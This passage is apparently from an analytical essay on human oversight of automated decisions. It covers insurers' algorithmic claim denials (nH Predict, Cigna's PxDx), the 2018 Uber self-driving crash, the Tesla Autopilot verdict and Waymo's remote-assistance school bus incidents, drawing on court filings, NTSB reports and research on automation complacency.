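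These accounts are compatible. A coordinator under pressure to meet a target can refer a patient as soon as the predicted date approaches, so the software may influence which cases doctors review, even if doctors make every refusal. Automation bias may then lead the doctor to accept the date. Whether this happened at naviHealth is still in dispute.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then ended his coverage based on the algorithm's prediction. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that began in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, knowing that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, although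 about 90 per cent of appeals succeed.

UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that Lokken had physical therapy in July 2022, that someone appealed on his behalf and that the company did not cover his care after the refusal. The company denies any liability and says it acted reasonably and in good faith. It has said publicly that medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

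In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. He also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process first, according to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025).

The contract claims depend on a promise in UnitedHealth's plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. In principle, whether the company kept that promise does not depend on whether its refusals were medically sound or nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

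In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors, how the company rewarded staff and what its internal AI review board did. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) exempts the software's data, rules and source code. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how staff used the predictions without being able to test how good the predictions were.

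The magistrate judge cited a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The software may have caused the rise, but so may naviHealth's staff and procedures, which UnitedHealth acquired with it. The judge deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions until later in the case.

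No court has yet found that UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege. In September 2026 the company said the court had not yet certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all affected members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

### Refusals in 1.2 seconds

Cigna, another large insurer, provides clearer evidence of doctors signing denials without reviewing them. Its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system, which is much simpler than nH Predict, checks whether the procedure on a claim matches a diagnosis for which Cigna pays. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from company documents and interviews with former officials, that Cigna's doctors could reject mismatched claims without opening the patient's file. It also reported that they had refused over 300,000 claims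 in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 refusals, or about 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, in a remark repeated in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. The doctor said 50 refusals took ten seconds.

Cigna says it uses PxDx to check that claims are coded correctly, The Hospitalist reports. It has also said that the check covers common, low-cost procedures and takes place after treatment, so it denies nobody care. This reasonably answers the charge that PxDx stops treatment. For most patients the harm is probably an unexpected bill, which is much less serious than losing a place in a nursing facility.

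Cigna's defence is weaker against the charge that doctors signed medical judgements they had not made. A doctor cannot make a medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, so the review is too short for any claim that needs one. If matching codes is enough to settle a claim, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna could tell patients that a program refused it.

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in California in 2023. On 30 October 2026 they asked the court to certify a class of 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

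### What successful appeals say about the other refusals

The Lokken plaintiffs' figure of 90 per cent covers only refusals that patients appealed, though people often quote it as nH Predict's error rate. If patients appeal 2 in every 1,000 refusals and win 90 per cent of those appeals, the insurer reverses an average of 1.8 refusals per 1,000. The appeals don't show whether the 998 unappealed refusals were right.

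Let *a* be the share of refusals that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals they win, and *w* the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. If every refusal reversed on appeal was wrong and every refusal upheld was right, the overall share of wrong refusals is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*. With *a* = 0.002 and *r* = 0.9, this is 0.0018 + 0.998*w*. The share could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent to 99.98 per cent, depending almost entirely on *w*, which appeals do not measure.

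*w* may be lower than 90 per cent, because patients with strong cases, and with doctors willing to help them, are more likely to appeal. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because the appeal supplied a missing document, or because fighting it would cost more than paying. But many people don't appeal because they are ill or confused, or don't know they can, and their cases may be just as strong.

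The estimate that patients appeal 0.2 per cent of refusals is doubtful for Medicare Advantage. PBS News Hour gave the same share for 49 million refusals by American insurers in 2021, but members of Medicare Advantage plans appeal far more often when an insurer refuses prior authorisation. ProPublica reported that a congressional committee put the share at about one in five for Cigna's plans. The best data on nursing facilities are in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the federal health department's inspector general on 19 companies in June 2024.

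| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Reversals as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken plaintiffs' allegation | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2023 (HEALTH CARE un-covered) | About 12% | Over 80% | About 10% |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (ProPublica) | About 20% | About 80% | About 16% |
| Admission to nursing facilities, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% | About 17% |

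The last row is much stronger evidence than the first. Insurers reversed about one in six of their refusals to admit patients to nursing facilities, and that share counts every unappealed refusal as correct. naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14 per cent of them, while insurers refused 11 per cent of those they handled themselves. Patients won 97 per cent of their appeals against naviHealth's refusals, and 99.7 per cent for UnitedHealth's own plans, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

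None of this isolates the effect of nH Predict. The inspector general examined admissions, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying during a stay, and patients won nearly all such appeals across the 19 companies combined. UnitedHealth states that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals. Yet MedCity News (2026) reports that UnitedHealth refused 66 per cent of requests for the former and 71 per cent for the latter, so an insurer can evidently refuse a great deal of care without this software.

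To estimate *w*, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. About 400 cases would give the share of wrong refusals to within roughly five percentage points. For a 2022 report, federal inspectors reviewed a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals of all kinds and found that 13 per cent were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. That is still about one refusal in eight, though far below 90 per cent.

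### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing wider use of prior authorisation under a model called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The test runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators.

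The contractors are technology companies that combine AI with clinician review. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), they earn a share of the savings from reducing unnecessary care and meeting performance targets. A refusal saves the same amount whether the treatment was useless or necessary, so patients depend on those targets to make wrongful refusals cost the contractors money.

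A licensed clinician must decide every refusal in Medicare's test of AI-screened prior authorization, and the test excludes emergency care, according to Particle.news' *Medicare to Test AI-Screened Prior Authorization in Six States Starting in 2026*. However, the clinician works within a process whose operator earns more when Medicare spends less.

Early results from the six states show delayed care and strain on providers, according to an analysis by a Washington Post service cited in RISE Health's *Medicare WISeR prior authorization pilot program causing care delays*. Data from 16 hospitals in Washington state, published by Senator Cantwell's office in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, also show longer waits. Both the senator and the hospitals have reasons to dislike the pilot, but hospitals can measure delays directly.

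It is harder to tell whether the contractors refuse the right requests. In June the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) asked CMS for decision times and the numbers of approvals, refusals and appeals. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes a finding by Congress's auditor that could lead to the model's repeal, possibly before there is enough evidence to answer the question.

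### Whether a signature rule changes anything

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An AI tool also may not base its conclusion solely on data about a group, so a refusal could not rest only on a comparison with six million other patients. The law would not have protected Lokken, even in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

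SB 1120 requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, which a doctor who never opens the file cannot do. But it sets no minimum time for a review, and California's deadlines limit only how long an insurer may take. A patient who receives a refusal with a doctor's name on it can't tell whether the doctor spent ten minutes on her case or one second. Becker's noted in its report on PxDx that many states already required medical directors to review patient files. Those rules evidently did not prevent refusals in batches.

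The requirement still has some value because a named doctor remains answerable for each refusal. But a doctor who never opens the file lacks the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs. European rules on solely automated decisions also raise the question of when human involvement is real.

Doctors' time is also expensive. Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or the work of more than 70 full-time doctors for two months. An insurer that is required only to get a doctor's signature therefore has a strong incentive to have doctors sign without taking time to review the case.

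A legal minimum of five minutes per claim would be crude because some claims need less time, and a doctor could leave a file open while doing something else. Regulators would learn more if insurers had to report how long doctors spend on refusals and how often doctors reject the software's suggestion. Independent review of a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, would be a better test of the software than the rejection rate. As with the agreement rates in Utah, a rejection rate near zero would not show that the software was right.

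## The 2018 Uber crash and the human who was meant to watch

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on a human supervisor to correct the car's mistakes. At 45 mph, a supervisor may have two or three seconds to notice a mistake and correct it, and nobody can extend that time the way an insurer can give its doctors longer to review a refusal.

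The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents and leaves legal blame to the courts. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and cameras. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras, lidar (a laser scanner) and its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, aged 44, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

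### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software labelled Herzberg | Where it expected her to go | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction | Radar detects her; Vasquez has just looked down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car is about 243 feet away |
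| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The hold ends and an alert sounds; Vasquez has looked up |
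| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict her path. It labelled each object by type, then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that type and the positions it had already recorded. Whenever the label changed, it discarded those positions and started again. Herzberg's label changed so often that the software seldom detected that she was moving. When a label lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or bicycle normally would.

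The software never labelled the victim a pedestrian, and the correct label might not have prevented the crash. Uber's design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The software could predict such a path only from a person's movements, and only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified her as fully in the car's path, and avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity. In such cases the car delayed braking for one second so that the software could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. It gave the operator no warning when this delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though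 harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Uber feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason. The worry was sensible, since 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Uber car. The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be technically reasonable. The rule against braking hard if the danger remained after the one-second delay is harder to defend.

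A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the earlier seconds mattered more than the lost second that press accounts often dwell on. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the emergency began, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39. However, Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. If the car had instead started braking 3.9 seconds before impact, a steady deceleration of about 3 m/s² would have stopped it before it reached her.

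### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians, but both switched off when Uber's software took over from the driver. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its emergency brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably somewhat overstates how well the brake would have performed. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a real car and a dummy, the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

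An ordinary Volvo was in some respects better equipped to avoid hitting a pedestrian than Uber's self-driving version. Engineers fixed both technical problems before Uber resumed testing that December.

### Vasquez, Uber and the state of Arizona

Vasquez had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road where Herzberg died. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds, then looked up about one second before impact.

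The operator told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", ABC15 reported. The NTSB found that the street lighting was good enough to see her. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet. The officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for someone, so that distance overstates how far away an operator would normally spot a pedestrian. Allowing for the bend in the road, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

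The NTSB named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system too little because it seldom fails. The NTSB traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed, as did weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

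Uber banned phones in its test cars and had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after a report that someone had broken a rule. These checks caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others, so it knew about the problem before the crash. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance.

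Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the operator behind the wheel, because a new tablet had made recording simpler and the change let it run more cars. The NTSB leaves this change out of its formal statement of cause but criticises it in its findings. It left no second person to notice hazards, and the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to record events. She would also have found it much harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

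Arizona asked developers of cars with nobody inside for a written statement that the cars met basic requirements. It asked for nothing comparable when an operator was on board, so the state treated Vasquez's presence as a sufficient safeguard without checking how Uber trained or supervised her. Pennsylvania responded to the crash with guidance in July 2018 that called for a second operator, or enhanced training for a single one, in tests above 25 mph.

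In March 2019 prosecutors said they found no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family less than two weeks after her death. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

### Why people are bad at watching reliable machines

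The NTSB cites research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring which found that the less often a system failed, the more likely people were to miss its failures. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. From experience, she had little reason to expect the next lap to be different.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why diligence doesn't solve this problem. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Employers may try to keep operators alert by requiring a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Uber's operators likewise had to note unusual events and keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but a person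 can hold that position while thinking about something else.

A long spell of monitoring also leaves people less ready to take over. Their manual skills decline without practice, and if they have to step in suddenly, they act on very little information. In the factories Bainbridge studied, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When Vasquez looked up, she had about a second to see Herzberg, realise that the car was not braking, and steer.

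Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and flight decks. A city street offers more to look at than a control panel, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to cars. But Uber let operators drive for up to four and a half hours before a mandatory break, and no plausible adjustment to the half-hour limit would justify that. After the crash, Uber reduced the maximum to two hours.

The vigilance research also doesn't fully explain what Vasquez did. Her show was already playing when the car left the garage, so she didn't start out trying to pay attention and gradually fail. The NTSB nevertheless calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That seems to explain why she thought she could get away with it, but it doesn't make her less responsible for the choice.

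Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare events that a person must notice quickly. The Tempe logs contain some evidence that this could have worked. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned Vasquez that its software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A similar warning when the radar first detected Herzberg would have left her just enough time to stop. But the software had not yet identified Herzberg as a danger, and operators would soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounded for every uncertain object. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised against building the system at all if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

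Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* indicates that later research has not removed the problem. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating people mainly as a source of error, since many safety measures depend on their ability to adapt. That objection is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because people adapt well when they are involved in a task, and Uber's operators spent most of their time uninvolved. Companies that run driverless taxis have since removed this job from the car, though some keep staff who help remotely.

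### Whether anyone was responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. When a machine learns from experience, its makers can't fully predict or control what it does, so it may cause harm for which nobody is to blame.

No engineer could have predicted that the software in the Tempe crash would label this particular woman a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. But engineers knew that it would sometimes mislabel things, because a system under development always makes mistakes. Uber's staff also knew that people cross roads where they shouldn't. Operators routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

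The obvious reply to Matthias is therefore that there was no responsibility gap in Tempe, because Uber's choices explain the crash. People at Uber decided to discard an object's earlier positions, delay braking, switch off Volvo's emergency brake, remove the second operator and leave the recordings largely unwatched. They could have decided otherwise, and Uber reversed every one of these decisions within nine months. In Uber's simulation, a September 2018 version of the software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash predictable and avoidable.

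This reply is convincing about Uber as a company but less so about any individual in it. The engineer who delayed the braking could assume that an attentive operator was watching, and the manager who removed the second operator could point to the simpler tablet. Each decision looked tolerable as long as the other safeguards worked, but somebody needed to ask what would happen if several failed together. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety, without experience in safety management. Senior managers are responsible for leaving safety work in that state. This is a more ordinary failing than the one Matthias described, though perhaps no easier to prosecute.

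### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents with automated systems and found that blame tends to fall on a person who had limited control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and those behind it. MIT Technology Review applied the idea to the Tempe crash, where headlines first blamed Uber but the coverage changed within days.

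The outcome in court fits Elish's account well. Vasquez is the only person convicted of a crime over Herzberg's death, although the NTSB found serious failures throughout the company. Elish's other condition, limited control, fits less well. Vasquez could override the software at any moment by braking or steering, and she would probably have prevented the death if she had been watching the road instead of entertaining herself, which she knew was against the rules.

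Vasquez would be a much clearer example of an operator unfairly blamed if she had looked down for the same five seconds to record an unusual event on the tablet, as Uber required. Herzberg would still have died, and the public might still have blamed Vasquez. In the actual case, Vasquez deserved some of the blame, and the injustice is mainly that others received so little of it.

### Meaningful human control

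In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard for judging such arrangements before anything goes wrong. They argue that people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions: its behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, and that behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The theory does not require anyone to have a hand on the controls.

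Uber's car failed the first condition. The software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, though the reason not to run them over is just as strong there. It also gave too much weight to a smooth ride. Even after the one-second check was over and a collision was certain, the design ruled out hard braking, though there was no longer any good reason to avoid it.

The second condition is harder to apply. The NTSB found that Vasquez had the necessary training and knew how the system worked, so on a lenient reading the condition was met. But on that reading, any company could meet it by training someone and putting her in the driver's seat. A better reading would also require that a person in that role can realistically do what it demands. Uber gave one operator a task that people do badly, had her do it for hours at a time, and seldom checked on her. On this reading the car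 failed the second condition too, and would have failed it on all the uneventful laps before the crash.

The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone help people judge who should answer for a death. The main advantage of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory over these two ideas is that Uber or Arizona could have used its conditions beforehand to see that a person in the seat was not enough. However, the conditions don't specify how much attention or understanding would be enough.

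### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami has since had to divide the blame between an inattentive driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

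Autopilot can steer and keep its distance from other cars, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. The NTSB had found inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, including the 2016 collision with a white truck. It also warned that names such as Autopilot can confuse the public about a car's abilities.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million to punish Tesla, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

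The verdict shows that jurors can hold a driver mostly responsible and still hold the manufacturer partly responsible. It does not show that the Arizona prosecutors were wrong about Uber, because they had to decide separately whether to charge each party, whereas a civil jury can split responsibility into percentages. Uber's position was arguably worse than Tesla's, because Vasquez was its employee and it could have trained, filmed and dismissed her. Tesla can't discipline its drivers in the same way because they are customers, so any check on their attention has to come from the car.

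Tesla has appealed, and how far a manufacturer must go is now part of the dispute. The case was still pending in summer 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) that the verdict would expand the law by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Another group, WLF (2026), argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive award cut to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

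Drivers who use such systems must still watch the road, which McGee failed to do, and dozens of similar lawsuits are under way. If the appeal court only reduces the punitive damages, as the three states propose, Tesla will owe about $170 million and still share responsibility for a crash its customer could have prevented. If the court rules for Tesla outright, McGee alone will be legally responsible.

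## Driverless Waymo taxis and their remote helpers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software can't classify what its sensors detect, it can send a question to a person hundreds of miles away. Unlike Vasquez, who had to notice that the car was about to fail after hours in which almost nothing happened, a remote helper gets a question only when there is something to look at, so boredom matters less. But the software has to detect that it needs help, and the helper has to answer correctly.

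### What a remote helper does

Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. This scale is separate from the five levels of agent autonomy described earlier. A Level 4 car does all the driving within a limited area and set of conditions. If something fails, it must bring itself to a safe stop, because it has no driver to take over. SAE defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless vehicle. The definition excludes remote steering and braking.

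According to Waymo's public descriptions, helpers see live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what its sensors have detected. They answer a specific question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software uses the reply as one more piece of information and keeps control of the car. This makes practical sense because a mobile connection can lag or drop out, which would be dangerous if someone were steering over it, but a car that is only waiting for an answer can usually stay where it is.

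Although the helper officially only advises the car, a reply can determine what the car does next. Durham's risk scores often determined what officers did in a similar way, but in that case a machine was advising people.

### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side that signal other traffic to stop. The road has two through lanes each way with no divider, and Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), uses video to reconstruct what followed.

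An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

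The Austin car had done the right thing until a remote helper gave it a wrong answer, whereas in Tempe a person failed to correct the machine's mistake. The NTSB has not yet explained why the helper answered "No". Four cars had already driven past, which may have made the bus look inactive, or the video may have been poor. It would be a mistake to blame the helper, as many people first blamed Vasquez, before knowing what the helper could see and how long Waymo allowed for a reply.

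The design also deserves scrutiny, because a wrong "No" sent an empty car past a bus that children were boarding, while a wrong "Yes" would only have kept it waiting for perhaps a minute.

Suppose the software estimates a 90 per cent chance that a school bus's signals are active before it asks a helper, and helpers answer such questions wrongly one time in 50. A "No" multiplies the odds of active signals, initially 9 to 1, by 0.02/0.98. This lowers them to about 0.18 to 1, or a 16 per cent chance, and a sensible driver would not pass the bus at those odds. Waymo's software may weigh replies quite differently, but leaving the software in control is a weak safeguard if one mistaken word is enough to move the car. Waymo could ask a second helper before a car passes a school bus, or have the car wait until the bus moves.

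It is harder to say how bad the Waymo's behaviour was because five other drivers also broke the law. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a survey-based estimate from an association of state officials that drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company was confident its cars were better than human drivers around school buses. They may well be better than the average driver. However, Texas doesn't excuse drivers because others around them also broke the law, and there is no obvious reason to treat a company differently.

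### The recall and the incidents after it

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Waymo in October 2025 after media reports that one of its cars had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA wrote to the company in December that the car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near pupils who were getting off, and turned left around it.

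Waymo explained the cause of a related fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form manufacturers have to file. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

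A driver should make way for a bus driver who wants to move, but should stay stopped while children are getting on or off. The software applied the first rule when the second should have overridden it. Calinescu and colleagues want engineers to look for such conflicts before deployment. In this case, though, the feature had been present for some time and caused the behaviour only after engineers changed the prediction method, so checking the rules once would probably not have been enough.

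Waymo's first known case was on 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Because the fleet runs on one program, a bad update affects thousands of cars at once, but the company can also correct them all in under two weeks, faster than anyone could correct thousands of bad human drivers.

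The software update did not fully fix the problem. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the district's lawyer had described one earlier case in which a car went past while a pupil was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop running when children travel to and from school. An NHTSA official, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Two months later the district repeated its request, and by then it had documented 23 incidents. The NTSB is also investigating an incident from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving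 a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified in its earlier inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix, according to a summary of the filing on the small news site Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

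The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though a majority came after it, because the later period is much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 40 school weeks have passed since. If half the incidents fell on each side of that date, the weekly number dropped by more than three-quarters. If nine in ten came afterwards, it doubled. Without the confidential total and the dates of the incidents, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell which is closer to the truth. Waymo's reply doesn't settle the question either, since a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

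The January incident on East Oltorf Street also had a different cause from the one in the recall. The car stopped and would apparently have stayed stopped if the helper had answered correctly, so a better rule about blocking buses would not have helped. The later incidents may have several causes, which NHTSA's query is meant to identify. The NTSB could add more about the helper's part, but its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the Austin case as ongoing in April 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

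### The child in Santa Monica

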